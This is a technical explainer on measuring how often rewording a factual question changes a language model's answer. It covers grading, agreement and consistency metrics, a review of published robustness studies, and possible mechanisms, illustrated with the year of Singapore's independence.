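$$\text{total variance} = \underbrace{\operatorname{mean}\big[p_i(1-p_i)\big]}_{\text{chance}} + \underbrace{\operatorname{Var}(p_i)}_{\text{wording}}.$$

The total is 0.109 for both invented models, but it comes entirely from the chance term for the model that ignores wording and entirely from the wording term for the other model. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) applies the same split to whole benchmarks, with questions in place of wordings.

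For the model that ignores wording, two answers disagree about 22% of the time, whether the wording is the same or different. For the model with one bad wording, two answers disagree 25% of the time when the wordings differ and never when the wording is the same. Faghih and colleagues ran this comparison on four models, with seven wordings per question and five samples of each, at a temperature of 0.7. Answers to different wordings disagreed more than answers to the same wording in 11 of 12 combinations of model and benchmark. In the other combination, the model got only about 1% of the questions right, which leaves little room for grades to differ.

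Keeping the temperature the same for both kinds of pair is important to that design. Rabinovich and colleagues compared greedy answers across wordings with ten samples of one wording at a temperature of 0.5. This suits their aim of predicting accuracy, but it doesn't isolate the effect of wording, because the temperature changes too. *Measurement Validity in LLM Cultural Alignment* (2026) similarly uses ten random repeats of one prompt but runs 30 prompt variants at temperature zero. A study with only one run per wording can't separate the effect of wording from random variation between runs. *Brittlebench* (2026) therefore describes its estimate of the wording effect as an upper bound.

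### Grading the replies

Before comparing replies, a program has to find the answer in each one and convert it to a standard form, a step known as normalization. Here the standard form is the year alone, so "9 August 1965", "09/08/1965" and "nineteen sixty-five" all become 1965. Each reply is then graded as correct, incorrect or not attempted, the grades Faghih and colleagues used for factual questions. "I'm not sure" counts as not attempted. The incomplete replies in the answer key, such as "in the 1960s", fit best under the same grade because they aren't false but don't give a year. The tester should store the year beside the grade, because some of the scores below are calculated using the year.

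Checking whether a reply contains "1965" can pass wrong answers. Rabinovich and colleagues counted a reply as correct if any part of it matched a listed answer, so "film director" passed where the listed answer was "director". This rule is sensible for occupations, but for Singapore it would also pass "Singapore became independent in 1963 and left Malaysia in 1965" and "It was 1963, not 1965", which both contain the right year but give the wrong one for independence.

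Taking the first year in the reply would catch both of these, but it would also reject "British rule ended in 1963; Singapore became a separate country in 1965", which the answer key accepts. A rule that rejects any reply with two different years would reject it too. No rule based only on the digits can work, because an acceptable reply and an unacceptable one can both contain 1963 followed by 1965. Rabinovich and colleagues also kept only the first sentence of the replies from two models that tended to run on. If the acceptable reply had a full stop instead of a semicolon, keeping only the first sentence would remove the answer.

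One solution is to make the model put its answer in a fixed place. In *RoParQ*, a test of reworded multiple-choice questions, Choi (2025) told models to write the final choice after a set phrase so that a program could find it. The tester could add "End your reply with the year on a separate line" to the Singapore questions, but it has to go on all eight or none, since a difference in answer format would otherwise be mixed up with the difference in wording. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026) likewise requires prompt variants to share the same answer format, reasoning level and scoring method. However, the added line makes the eight questions more alike than those people type, and it pushes a model that would have explained both dates into choosing one.

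The other solution is to read the replies. Reading eight takes a couple of minutes, so there's no reason to automate it. With a few hundred, a program can grade the replies that contain a single year and nothing that looks like a denial, and a person can grade the rest.

### Checking a grading model

Researchers usually have a language model grade the replies because there are many thousands of them. The model receives the question, the answer key and the reply, and returns one of the three grades. In their first study, Faghih and colleagues used four grading models and accepted a grade only if at least three agreed, including both OpenAI models. In the follow-up, if the graders couldn't agree on any one model's reply to a wording, they dropped that wording for every model. This keeps doubtful grades out of the scores. But graders are most likely to split on replies that mention both 1963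 and 1965, so the rule probably also removes some of the wordings on which models are least stable.

Language models used as graders can agree and still be wrong, particularly if they were trained on similar text. The wording of their instructions can also affect the grades. *Prompt Lottery in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) analysed 50 grading prompts and found that a stricter output format was associated with somewhat higher agreement between models, but that no feature of the wording raised agreement consistently. Its measure compares models with one another, so it doesn't show whether the grades are right, which a tester needs to know.

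To check the machine's grades, people have to grade a sample of the replies themselves. A random sample from a strong model would consist almost entirely of "1965", which any grader can mark correctly, so the tester should include a large share of the replies that contain two or more years and of those that contain none. Two people grade each reply independently, using the answer key but without seeing the machine's grade, and then settle their disagreements. The tester should also record how often they disagreed at first. If two careful people disagree on one reply in twenty, the answer key probably needs another line.

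Simple agreement between the machine and the people can be misleading. Suppose that people mark 180 of 200 replies correct and 20 incorrect, and that the grading model passes all 200. The two agree on 90% of the replies, although the grader hasn't caught a single mistake. Cohen's kappa, a common measure of agreement, corrects for this:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}.$$

Here $p_o$ is the observed agreement and $p_e$ is the agreement expected by chance, given how often each side uses each grade. In the example, $p_o$ is 0.9 and $p_e$ is $0.9 \times 1 + 0.1 \times 0 = 0.9$, so kappa is zero. The tester should also count the wrong replies that the grader passed and the right replies that it failed. Because the sample overrepresents difficult replies, the tester needs to reweight these counts before using them to calculate an overall error rate.

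Even a low error rate can distort the strict scores. If the grader wrongly fails 2% of correct replies at random, a flawless model passes all eight wordings for only $0.98^8$, or about 85%, of the facts. Errors that depend on the wording are worse, because they look like the effect the test is meant to measure. For example, the formal wording might draw longer replies that mention both years, and the grader might misjudge them. The tester can reduce this risk by always showing the grader the base question, whichever wording the model received.

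### Scoring the answers

Let $a_1, \dots, a_n$ be the normalized answers to the $n$ wordings of a question, and let $c_i$ be 1 if answer $i$ is correct and 0 otherwise. Accuracy is the average grade:

$$\text{accuracy} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} c_i.$$

All-wordings accuracy and any-wording accuracy are also simple functions of the grades. For a single fact,

$$\text{all-wordings} = \prod_{i=1}^{n} c_i, \qquad \text{any-wording} = 1 - \prod_{i=1}^{n} (1 - c_i).$$

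The product on the left is 1 only if every answer is correct, and the expression on the right is 1 if at least one is. Averaging over many facts turns both into percentages.

Pairwise consistency doesn't use the answer key. It is the share of all pairs of wordings that get the same answer. There are $n(n-1)/2$ pairs, and if $n_v$ is the number of times the answer $v$ occurs, then

$$\text{pairwise consistency} = \frac{\sum_v n_v(n_v - 1)}{n(n-1)}.$$

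Elazar and colleagues used this measure for ParaRel. Entropy is another way to describe how spread out the answers are. With $p_v = n_v/n$ as the share of answer $v$,

$$H = -\sum_v p_v \log_2 p_v.$$

It is zero when all the answers match and largest when all of them differ.

In an invented run, seven answers are 1965 and one is 1963. Accuracy is 7/8, or 87.5%. The seven matching answers form 21 of the 28 possible pairs, so pairwise consistency is 75%. The wrong answer lowers consistency more than accuracy because it is in seven pairs, none of which match. Entropy is $0.875 \times 0.193 + 0.125 \times 3$, or about 0.54 bits. The all-wordings score is 0 and the any-wording score is 1. The table compares this run with four others, also invented.

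| Eight answers | Pairwise consistency | Accuracy | All-wordings | Any-wording | Entropy (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1965 every time | 100% | 100% | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 1965 seven times, 1963 once | 75% | 87.5% | 0 | 1 | 0.54 |
| 1965 four times, 1963 four times | 43% | 50% | 0 | 1 | 1.00 |
| 1963 every time | 100% | 0% | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Eight different wrong years | 0% | 0% | 0 | 0 | 3.00 |

A model that gives 1963 for all eight answers has the same consistency and entropy as one that gives 1965 for all eight, so neither measure can replace accuracy. Accuracy can't replace them either, because it is zero both for the model that always answers 1963 and for one that gives eight different wrong years. The first model has learned the wrong year or is using another meaning of "independence", while the second appears to be guessing.

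Faghih and colleagues define the mismatch rate as the share of questions on which the answer to the original wording differs from the majority answer. For a single fact, the rate is either 0 or 1, and it depends on which wording the tester regards as the original. The same eight answers produce a mismatch if the lone 1963 came from the original wording, but not if it came from the misspelt one. The majority answer is correct in both cases. If four answers are 1965 and four are 1963, there is no majority, so the tester needs a rule for ties before the run.

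All the measures of agreement also depend on what counts as the same answer. For factual questions, Faghih and colleagues compare grades, not answers. If a model gives eight different wrong years, its consistency is 0% when the years are compared but 100% when the grades are compared, because all eight are graded "incorrect". For mathematics problems, they calculate the measures both ways. A tester who has stored the years should do the same for Singapore, because a model that alternates between 1959 and 1963 is unstable even though its grades never change.

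Rabinovich and colleagues instead score two answers by how similar they are, so "politician" and "german politician" get 0.70. Partial credit makes sense for occupations, but 1963 and 1965 are different answers to the Singapore question, even if a program scores them as similar.

Abstentions count against accuracy just as wrong answers do, but they do less harm. A model that answers five of eight questions correctly and declines three has the same accuracy as one that gives a wrong year for those three, so the tester should report the share of abstentions beside accuracy. A model that declined all eight would score as perfectly consistent if the program treated "not attempted" as an answer. *Measurement Validity in LLM Cultural Alignment* avoids a similar mistake by marking the spread as undefined when fewer than two valid responses remain. For the Singapore question, the tester could calculate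 consistency only over the replies that contain a year and state how many there were.

Other published scores rearrange the same information. Faghih and colleagues report the probability that two randomly drawn wordings get different grades, $1 - \sum_v p_v^2$. For the run with one wrong answer this is 21.9%, slightly less than the 25% of pairs that disagree, because the formula allows the same wording to come up twice. Choi takes the standard deviation of a model's accuracy across three wordings, averages it over all questions and converts the result to a logarithmic scale:

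$$\text{XParaCon} = -\log_2(\text{average standard deviation}).$$

A score of 3 means an average standard deviation of one eighth, and each further point halves it. A model that is always wrong would have a standard deviation of zero and an infinitely good score, so this measure also needs to be read alongside accuracy.

### More facts and more wordings

Two models with the same average accuracy over many facts can differ greatly in how much their answers depend on wording. For example, two models might be tested on eight facts with eight wordings each. The first answers six facts correctly under every wording and gets the other two wrong under every wording. The second answers every fact correctly under six wordings and incorrectly under two. Both have an average accuracy of 75%. The first model also scores 75% on both all-wordings and any-wording accuracy, while the second scores 0% on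 all-wordings accuracy and 100% on any-wording accuracy.

A weakness of the strict and lenient scores is that they depend on the number of wordings. If a model has a 90% chance of being right on each wording, and its errors are independent, it gets all $n$ wordings right with probability $0.9^n$. This is 43% for eight wordings and 12% for twenty, so the same model has a lower all-wordings accuracy when the list is longer. Any-wording accuracy rises with the number of wordings. Again assuming independence, a model with a 10% chance of being right on each wording gets at least one right 57% of the time with eight wordings and 88% with twenty.

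Real errors aren't independent, so the true change is usually smaller. A model that answers every wording correctly for 90% of the facts and no wording correctly for the rest has an all-wordings accuracy of 90% however long the list is. Most models presumably fall between this case and fully independent errors. Adding wordings to the list can never raise all-wordings accuracy.

This complicates comparisons even within one benchmark. ParaRel has between two and twenty patterns per relation, so a high score on Elazar and colleagues' strict measure is much harder to reach for some relations than for others. If a model gets each pattern right 90% of the time and its errors are independent, its chance of getting them all right falls from 81% with two patterns to 12% with twenty. A relation may have a low strict score only because annotators wrote more patterns for it.

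Faghih and colleagues offer a way around this. Let $A_q$ be the share of equivalent wordings of question $q$ that a model answers correctly. The chance of succeeding on all of $k$ randomly chosen wordings, averaged over questions, and the chance of succeeding on at least one are

$$\text{Reliable@}k = \operatorname{mean}_q\big[A_q^k\big], \qquad \text{Access@}k = \operatorname{mean}_q\big[1-(1-A_q)^k\big].$$

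The number $k$ is fixed, say at five, so questions with seven and with twenty wordings become comparable. To estimate the values from a set of $m$ wordings with $c$ correct answers, one counts how many groups of $k$ wordings contain only correct answers:

$$\widehat{\text{Reliable@}k} = \frac{\binom{c}{k}}{\binom{m}{k}}, \qquad \widehat{\text{Access@}k} = 1-\frac{\binom{m-c}{k}}{\binom{m}{k}}.$$

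For the Singapore run with seven correct answers out of eight, there are 56 possible groups of five wordings, and 21 of them leave out the wording the model got wrong, so Reliable@5 is 21/56, or 37.5%. Access@5 is 100%. These scores are more informative than an all-wordings score, which would be 0 whether the model failed once or seven times.

With $k$ at two, the two measures always add up to twice the average accuracy. So if two models have equal accuracy, the one that succeeds at least once on more questions must succeed twice on fewer. Two wordings can be enough for a large benchmark. Faghih and colleagues compared asking two wordings of half the questions with asking one wording of all of them, which takes the same number of prompts. The two methods estimated average accuracy about equally precisely on five of their six benchmarks, and the exception had only 106 questions.

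### Whether one correct answer shows knowledge

Faghih and colleagues describe any-wording accuracy as an approximate upper bound on a model's latent knowledge, which is knowledge the model has but doesn't always produce. They argue that a correct answer to an open question is very unlikely to be a guess. For example, a model that was asked for the capital of France and knew only that the answer was a city would have thousands of candidates. A correct answer to even one paraphrase would therefore be strong evidence that the model has the fact.

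This works for Paris but less well for Singapore. A model that had learned only that Singapore was a British colony that became independent in the 1960s would have ten candidate years. If it picked one at random for each of eight wordings, it would give 1965 at least once 57% of the time, as in the calculation above. Greedy decoding doesn't pick at random, but changes of wording could still move the model from one plausible year to another.

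ParaRel shows that a system can give correct answers without knowing the facts. Elazar and colleagues included a baseline that ignores the subject of the sentence and always gives the most common answer for the relation. It was right at least once for 23.2% of the facts, compared with 65.7% for BERT-large, the best of the language models on this measure. A model that varied its guesses would have more chances to be right than this baseline. ParaRel's fixed list of answers made guessing easier, but a question about a year of independence also has few realistic answers.

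A further experiment by Faghih and colleagues gives mixed support to their claim. They had models write several paraphrases of a SimpleQA question before answering it, expecting this to help bring out latent knowledge. Correct answers increased for six of the seven models. For GPT-3.5-turbo, they rose from 9.2% to 12.3%, but incorrect answers rose from 39.5% to 68.2% because the model abstained much less often. Among the questions it attempted, the share of correct answers fell from about 19% to 15%, which looks more like extra guessing than recovered knowledge. The GPT-4.1 results support the theory better, since correct answers rose by 2.4 percentage points and incorrect answers barely changed.

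The tester can check the claim for Singapore by asking each wording several times and looking at all the answers instead of only the best one. If the model has the fact but sometimes fails to produce it, 1965 should come up clearly more often than 1964 or 1966. If 1965 is one lucky guess among many, the neighbouring years should be about as common. A model that also answers 1965 to the control question about Jamaica may just favour that year. For a larger set of facts, the tester can estimate the chance $g$ of a correct guess and compare any-wording accuracy with $1-(1-g)^n$, the accuracy expected from guessing alone with $n$ wordings. If a model scores 60% with eight wordings and $g$ is about 10%, guessing alone would account for 57%.

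## How often rewording changes a factual answer

Rewording a benchmark's questions usually moves a model's average score by only a few percentage points, but it changes the answers to many individual questions. Published estimates of the share of answers that change range from under 5% to more than 80%. The estimates vary because the studies used different models, questions of different difficulty and form, and different ways of obtaining the new wordings.

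### Fill-in-the-blank tests

In 2021, Elazar and colleagues used ParaRel to test BERT and related models, which only fill in blanks and are much smaller than today's chatbots. BERT-large, one of the two best, gave the right answer for 48.1% of the facts with the original wording. Its answers to two different wordings of the same fact matched 61.1% of the time, and it was right under every wording for 29.5% of the facts. These figures are averages over 31 relations. The rate of matching answers varied widely between relations, with a standard deviation of 23 percentage points.

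The baseline ignores the subject of the sentence and always gives the most common answer for the relation. It was 100% consistent and 23.1% accurate. Because its answers never change, its all-wordings accuracy was also 23.1%, higher than that of three of the seven language models. One of the three was RoBERTa-large, which got 43.2% of the facts right with the original pattern but only 22.5% right with every pattern.

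Larger versions of the same model were slightly more consistent than smaller ones, by two to four percentage points.

### Multiple-choice and yes-or-no questions

Offering the model a short list of answers makes grading easy but limits how much the answers can vary. Lunardi, Della Mea and colleagues (2025) tested 34 models on nearly 53,000 four-option questions in *On Robustness and Reliability of Benchmark-Based Evaluation of LLMs*. The questions came from six benchmarks covering school science, reading comprehension, common sense and academic subjects. They used GPT-4o mini to reword each question five ways. Averaged over the models, about 70% to 85% of the questions got the same answer in all six wordings, including the original. Between 2% and 6% of questions, depending on the benchmark, got three or four different answers.

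That average includes some models that were hardly answering the questions. Four of them, including two versions of an older model called BLOOM, have the same accuracy as one another to two decimal places on each of the six benchmarks, between 22% and 27%, which is about what guessing among four options would give. Most likely, they always chose the same option number. Like the most-common-answer baseline in ParaRel, such a model never changes its answer, so it raises the average consistency.

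Lunardi and colleagues found that among models with up to 15 billion weights, the more accurate ones were less consistent (a correlation of −0.51), while among larger models the more accurate ones were more consistent (+0.79). They could only partly explain this result. Repeating one option number may also account for it. If several of the small models did this, they would be very consistent but very inaccurate, which would lower the first correlation.

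Most models also did a little worse on the new wordings. On MMLU, a collection of exam questions in 57 subjects, 28 of the 34 models scored higher with the original wording than with a random mix of wordings, five scored about the same and one scored lower. The ranking of the models hardly changed. Some of the loss may come from faulty rewordings, which the researchers had not yet checked by hand. They had told GPT-4o mini to complete any sentence fragment naturally. In HellaSwag, one of the benchmarks, models must choose the best continuation of an unfinished passage, so completing the passage first could change the question.

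Small models also change their answers when the wording stays the same. Pinhanez, Cavalin and colleagues (2026), in *Small Models Exhibit Limited Answer Consistency in Repetition Trials*, asked models the same multiple-choice questions repeatedly. Small models typically answered 50% to 85% of the questions consistently, while medium-sized models seemed to do much better. This range isn't directly comparable with the one from Lunardi and colleagues, who always took the most probable answer, but it suggests that chance may cause a good deal of a small model's instability in everyday use.

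The wording of a yes-or-no question can push a model towards one of the two answers. Takayama, Ohagi and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the Effect of Question Wording Variations on Answer Consistency*, reworded such questions with synonyms, antonyms and phrases that invite agreement. Many models answered yes more often when invited to agree, and they were particularly vulnerable to antonyms. For example, the right answer to both "Was Singapore an independent country in 1964?" and "Singapore was an independent country in 1964, wasn't it?" is no, but the second wording invites a yes. The right answer to "Was Singapore part of another country in 1964?" is yes, so a model that also answers yes to either of the other questions contradicts itself. A tendency to say yes doesn't affect a question that asks for a year, so the rates for one form of question may not hold for another.

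### Open questions with short answers

The first study by Faghih and colleagues is the closest published match to the Singapore test. It covered 13 models and four benchmarks, using greedy decoding. Its factual questions came from two of the benchmarks, with 1,129 from SimpleQA and 511 from TruthfulQA, which targets popular misconceptions. The other two, GSM8K and the harder MATH-500, contain mathematics problems. The table shows results for six of the models on SimpleQA.

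| Model | Correct, original wording | Correct, average over wordings | Correct at least once | Correct every time | Sets with more than one grade |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 38.3% | 37.4% | 49.2% | 25.0% | 29.7% |
| GPT-4o | 19.8% | 17.4% | 31.0% | 7.6% | 33.8% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 15.7% | 15.2% | 22.5% | 8.4% | 18.0% |
| GPT-3.5 | 9.1% | 7.1% | 14.8% | 2.1% | 39.8% |
| Qwen-3 32B | 4.2% | 4.0% | 8.7% | 1.6% | 35.5% |
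| Llama-3.1 8B | 0.9% | 1.0% | 2.5% | 0.3% | 4.2% |

GPT-4.1's average accuracy fell by less than one percentage point, but its answers received more than one grade in nearly 30% of question sets. The paper's percentages imply that GPT-4.1 correctly answered about 398 of the 1,040 SimpleQA questions in its results in their original wording. For about 45 of those, the majority grade across the rewordings was no longer "correct", while for about 46 of the other 642, it became "correct". The average barely changed because these gains and losses cancelled out, so comparing only the total number of correct answers before and after rewording would not reveal them.

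The figures in the last column of the table may be too low. Another table in the same paper gives the share of mixed sets separately for questions that GPT-4.1 got right in the original wording (33.9%) and for the rest (42.1%). Together these imply about 39% overall, but the last column gives 29.7%, and the paper doesn't explain the difference. The TruthfulQA figure has a similar problem. The paper reports mixed grades in 21.0% of GPT-4.1's sets, but it also reports that GPT-4.1 was right at least once on 85.7% of the questions and every time on 58.5%. The difference between those two percentages, 27.2%, is the share of questions with mixed grades, so 21.0% can't be right if the figures cover the same questions.

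A mixed set doesn't always contain a correct answer. "Not attempted" is one of the three grades, so a model that answers one wording wrongly and declines the next also counts as unstable. In the table, GPT-4.1 was right on some wordings but not all for 24.2% of the questions, so most of its mixed sets contain a correct answer. For Qwen-3 32B that figure is only 7.1%, although 35.5% of its sets have mixed grades. At least four fifths of its mixed sets therefore contain only wrong answers and abstentions. Such sets still matter to a user, who gets a false year from one wording and "I don't know" from another, but they aren't evidence that the model has stored the fact.

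Abstention also explains why Llama-3.1 8B looks so stable. It declined about 96% of the questions however the researchers worded them.

Some of the small losses in accuracy also come from models declining to answer more often. GPT-4o declined 55.8% of the questions in their original wording and 63.6% on average after rewording. The share it answered correctly fell by 2.4 percentage points and the share it answered wrongly fell by 5.3, so its accuracy on the questions it attempted rose from about 45% to 48%.

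The results on TruthfulQA look similar, but the scores are higher. GPT-4.1's accuracy fell from 76.3% with the original wording to an average of 73.7% when the questions were reworded. Qwen-3 1.7B is the clearest case of an unchanged score hiding changes on individual questions. Its accuracy was 16.9% under both the original-wording grade and the majority grade, although the two grades differed on 23.1% of the questions.

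Server noise can't explain most of these changes. In their follow-up, Faghih and colleagues found that the grade changed in 0.2% to 4.9% of cases when they repeated greedy runs with the same wording, and in up to 16.4% when they changed the wording. When they drew answers at random instead, two answers from Qwen-3 8B to the same TruthfulQA question got different grades 6.6% of the time if the wording was the same and 17.2% of the time if it differed.

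These results and ParaRel's come from tasks too different to show how much models have improved in the five years between them. BERT-large chose answers about fairly ordinary facts from a list, while GPT-4.1 had to produce its own answers to questions that it mostly got wrong. GPT-4.1's all-wordings accuracy on SimpleQA is about 65% of its accuracy on the original wording, and the same ratio for BERT-large on ParaRel was about 61%.

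### Larger models and written-out working

Faghih and colleagues also compared six sizes of the Qwen 3 model family, with and without written-out working before the answer. The table shows how often the answer to the original wording differed from the majority answer.

| Weights (billions) | TruthfulQA, direct answer | TruthfulQA, with working | SimpleQA, direct answer | SimpleQA, with working |
|---|---|---|---|---|
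| 0.6 | 21.9% | 20.0% | 9.1% | 28.4% |
| 1.7 | 23.1% | 17.7% | 21.8% | 13.7% |
| 4 | 19.0% | 10.9% | 20.3% | 18.8% |
| 8 | 15.7% | 8.0% | 16.3% | 20.2% |
| 14 | 11.7% | 9.9% | 16.3% | 19.2% |
| 32 | 13.7% | 9.5% | 15.0% | 20.5% |

Averaging over all four benchmarks, the researchers conclude that larger models give more stable answers and that writing out the working also makes answers more stable. The TruthfulQA columns fit that conclusion well. On SimpleQA, larger models are more stable only if we leave out the smallest model, which declined at least 90% of the questions and got none of the original questions right. Writing out the working made four of the six models less stable on SimpleQA, including the three largest.

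Results from the 32-billion-weight model suggest a possible reason. When it answered SimpleQA questions directly, 68% of its answers to the original wordings were wrong and 28% were abstentions. With working, the figures were 50% and 46%, which may have made it easier for a new wording to switch the model between a wrong answer and an abstention. The runs with working also covered fewer questions, so part of the difference may come from the sample.

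Lunardi and colleagues also got a mixed result when they had models write out five lines of reasoning and chose the answer by vote. Accuracy typically rose by less than 3%, while consistency fell by about 7%.

Choi compared ten models on RoParQ, and the larger ones were again more consistent. On the general-knowledge questions, XParaCon was 2.19 for Llama 3.1 with 8 billion weights, 3.22 with 70 billion and 3.27 with 405 billion. These scores correspond to average standard deviations of about 0.22, 0.11 and 0.10. Claude 3.5 Sonnet had the best score, 3.43.

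However, Choi had kept only questions on which the 8-billion-weight Llama model was inconsistent, so that model's score was bound to be poor. A slightly smaller model from Mistral got fewer of these questions right but had a better consistency score, 2.66. Comparing the 8- and 70-billion-weight models therefore exaggerates the benefit of size. Comparing the 70- and 405-billion-weight models avoids most of this problem, and there the extra size made very little difference.

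Choi's selection of questions gives a rough rate of how often rewording changes whether the small Llama model answers correctly. He asked it each question in three wordings, with the answer options in eight different orders. He kept a question if the model got all eight orders right for one or two of the wordings but not for all three. Of the 13,068 general-knowledge questions, 3,134 (24%) met this condition. A single wrong answer in 24 replies could put a question in this group, so the figure reflects the order of the options as well as the wording.

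### Wordings designed to cause errors

These studies used rewordings that were meant to be ordinary. *Hallucination-R1* instead trained a small model to write difficult ones, rewarding it most when a judging model accepted the new question as equivalent but the answering model got it wrong. The paper then tested various models, each on questions it had answered correctly in the original wording. GPT-5 got 6% to 10% of these questions wrong after one rewording, depending on the benchmark, and 15% to 26% wrong on at least one of five rewordings. Qwen2.5-3B, a small open model, got 38% to 48% wrong after one rewording and 82% to 87% wrong on at least one of five.

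These rates are not typical, partly for reasons unrelated to the trained writer. When a study starts only from questions the model answered correctly, accuracy can only fall. Questions the model barely got right can become failures, and the study includes no initially wrong answers that could become right and offset them. On PopQA, the researchers also graded by exact match, which can mark a correct answer wrong if it takes an unexpected form. But they counted any rewording the judge rejected as a pass for the model, which lowers the rates.

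The training may also matter less than the instructions. The researchers prompted the writing model to produce questions that expose weaknesses, and suggested double negatives, nested clauses and archaic language. They also gave this prompt to DeepSeek-V3, a much larger model without the special training. With one attempt per question, Qwen2.5-7B failed 50.8% of the TruthfulQA questions when DeepSeek-V3 reworded them and 45.5% when the trained model did. With five attempts, the two writing models were about equal.

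Strict scores, such as all-wordings accuracy, are especially sensitive to the source of the rewordings. Qwen3-8B's average accuracy on reworded PopQA questions rose from 14.3% with the trained writer's rewordings to 17.1% with its own, more cautious ones, while its all-wordings accuracy rose from 3.8% to 9.2%.

GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, is the newest leading model with published results of this kind. There appear to be none for the leading models of 2026, so the evidence is more than a year behind the best systems now in use. The most recent paper, *Knowledge After Collapse* (2026), tests small models such as Llama 3.2 3B and Qwen 3.5 4B. It found a difference between repeating the original wording and using a new one for the Llama model, but doesn't treat this as confirmed because an exact test gave p = 0.0625, the value when only five questions change, all in the same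 direction. Larger and more accurate models have mostly been steadier, so the newest ones probably are too, but that is a guess from trends.

### Difficult questions and famous facts

The results above don't separate famous facts from obscure ones, so difficulty has to serve as a proxy for fame. If a model gets half of all wordings of a question right, two randomly chosen wordings will differ in correctness half the time. If it gets 99% right, they will differ only about 2% of the time. They will also rarely differ if it gets almost none right. Rewording should therefore matter most for facts the model gets right about half the time, and least for those it almost always gets right or wrong.

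The measurements mostly fit this. BERT-large's answers to different patterns matched 65.2% of the time for facts it got right at least once, and 48.1% for the others. On TruthfulQA, GPT-4.1 received a mix of right and wrong grades in 22.7% of the sets where it got the original wording right, and in 54.2% of the rest. GPT-5 was also steadier on the benchmarks where it was more accurate. Among the questions it had originally got right, at least one of five difficult rewordings caused an error in 26.0% on SimpleQuestions (55% original accuracy), 17.6% on PopQA (69%) and 14.6% on TruthfulQA (83%).

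The pattern reverses for a weak model on hard questions. GPT-3.5 got only 9.1% of the SimpleQA questions right in the original wording, and 78.7% of the sets for those questions had mixed grades, compared with 45.8% of the other sets. The questions it got right were mostly at the edge of its knowledge, while on the rest it could be consistently wrong or consistently decline to answer.

The year of Singapore's independence is an easy question for a large model, so the rates of 30% and 39% from SimpleQA, where GPT-4.1 fails most of the questions, are poor guides to how it will do here. If such a model answers 1965 for 99% of equivalent wordings, and its errors are independent of each other, it will pass all eight wordings in the Singapore set about 92% of the time. A small model may be much less certain of the year. No published study appears to have tested this question, so these are only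 expectations.

Rewording a question can change a model's answer even on a familiar subject if there is a tempting wrong answer. On TruthfulQA, GPT-4.1 got 76.3% of questions right in the original wording but only 58.5% right in every wording. For Singapore's independence, the tempting wrong answer is 1963, so models may answer less consistently than they would for other well-known facts.

A model can do well on the original wording and still fail when the question is reworded. GPT-4.1 solved 94.0% of the GSM8K problems as originally worded, but its all-wordings accuracy was either 87.2% or 70.0%, depending on which of two conflicting tables in the paper is right. The drop should be smaller for the Singapore question, because a model has more chances to go wrong when solving a mathematics problem than when giving one year.

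Part of the drop may also come from faulty rewordings. When Faghih and colleagues also required GPT-5 to approve the GSM8K rewordings, the mismatch rate fell from 3.1% to 2.0% for GPT-4.1 and from 2.7% to 1.4% for GPT-4.1-mini, but stayed at about 12.7% for GPT-3.5. The counts are small (GPT-4.1's 3.1% was about 30 questions), but the pattern makes sense because faulty rewordings make up a larger share of a model's apparent failures when it rarely fails on sound ones.

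## Why a model answers one wording and misses another

Faulty rewordings and server noise explain some of the changed answers, but probably not most. The rest must come from how a model gets from a question's wording to a fact. Researchers have tested some parts of this process but are still guessing about others.

### From the words to the year

Most language models are transformers. They turn each token into a long list of numbers and revise the list in a series of layers. Within each layer, an attention step copies information from earlier tokens to later ones, and a feed-forward step adds information that the weights associate with the result. Geva and colleagues (2023), in *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models*, blocked attention between chosen tokens to see when the answer suffered. Their findings suggest roughly this sequence for the Singapore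 question:

1. Early layers add many associations to the numbers at "Singapore", which might include the port, Lee Kuan Yew and several dates.
2. The words "in what year" and "independent country" pass information about the kind of answer required to the end of the question.
3. Later layers use that information to pull a matching association from "Singapore", which raises the score of one year over the others.

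Rewording can interfere at any of these points. Its effect on the answer depends on how far ahead the right year was. If $z_{1965}$ and $z_{1963}$ are the scores of the two years, then at a temperature of 1

$$\frac{P(1965)}{P(1963)} = e^{\,z_{1965}-z_{1963}}.$$

In the invented example from the first section, 1965 scored about 2.7 higher than 1963 with one wording. The other wording reduced that gap by about 2.8, which put 1963 just ahead. If the gap had started at 6, the same reduction would have left 1965 about 25 times as likely as 1963. Rewording can therefore shift a model's scores on every fact but change its answer only on those where the correct answer had a small lead.

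For Singapore, such a shift most likely comes from the link between "independence" and "Britain", though this is only a hypothesis. In the text that models learn from, "Singapore" and "independence" probably occur most often with 1965. When "Britain" is added, the words also fit 1963, when British rule ended. Suppose a user writes, "I am reading about Britain's former colonies. In what year did Singapore become an independent country?" The answer is still 1965, but the opening sentence may raise the score of 1963, so the Singapore set excludes openings of this kind. Even a fair wording might have a weaker effect of the same sort. "Attained the status of an independent country" sounds like a history of decolonization and might evoke the link with Britain without naming it.

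A tester could check this by putting the same opening sentence before the question about The Gambia, which became independent directly from Britain in 1965. If the model's answer shifts towards 1963 for Singapore but stays at 1965 for The Gambia, a competing association is the likely cause. If both answers shift away from 1965, the extra sentence may be a distraction, and a neutral sentence about port cities should have the same effect.

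### Wordings that the training text lacks

A model may have seen a fact many times, but never in words similar to the question's. In ParaRel, Elazar and colleagues tested whether BERT-large knew where the Dutch politician Adriaan Pauw came from. It correctly completed "was born in" with Amsterdam, but chose Madagascar after "is native to" and Luxembourg in a sentence describing him as a person born in the missing place.

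A model can fail this way even when the vocabulary stays the same. BERT-large's answers disagreed about 21% of the time when two patterns used the same words in the same grammatical relation and differed only in details such as tense or word order. The rate was about 33% when the grammar changed but the vocabulary didn't.

Awkward phrasing makes this worse. In *The Effect of Scaling, Retrieval Augmentation and Form on the Factual Consistency of Language Models*, Hagström, Saynova and colleagues (2023) cleaned up ParaRel and found that unidiomatic wording, such as "died at Edinburgh" or "is named after Sun", was one of the features associated with inconsistent answers. The effect was similar in all the models they tested, including LLaMA models with up to 65 billion weights. They suggest that models learn grammar and fluency before facts, and may therefore give an answer that reads well instead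 of one that is true. A misspelling such as "independant" could cause a related problem, because the software may split it into tokens that rarely occur in text about independence.

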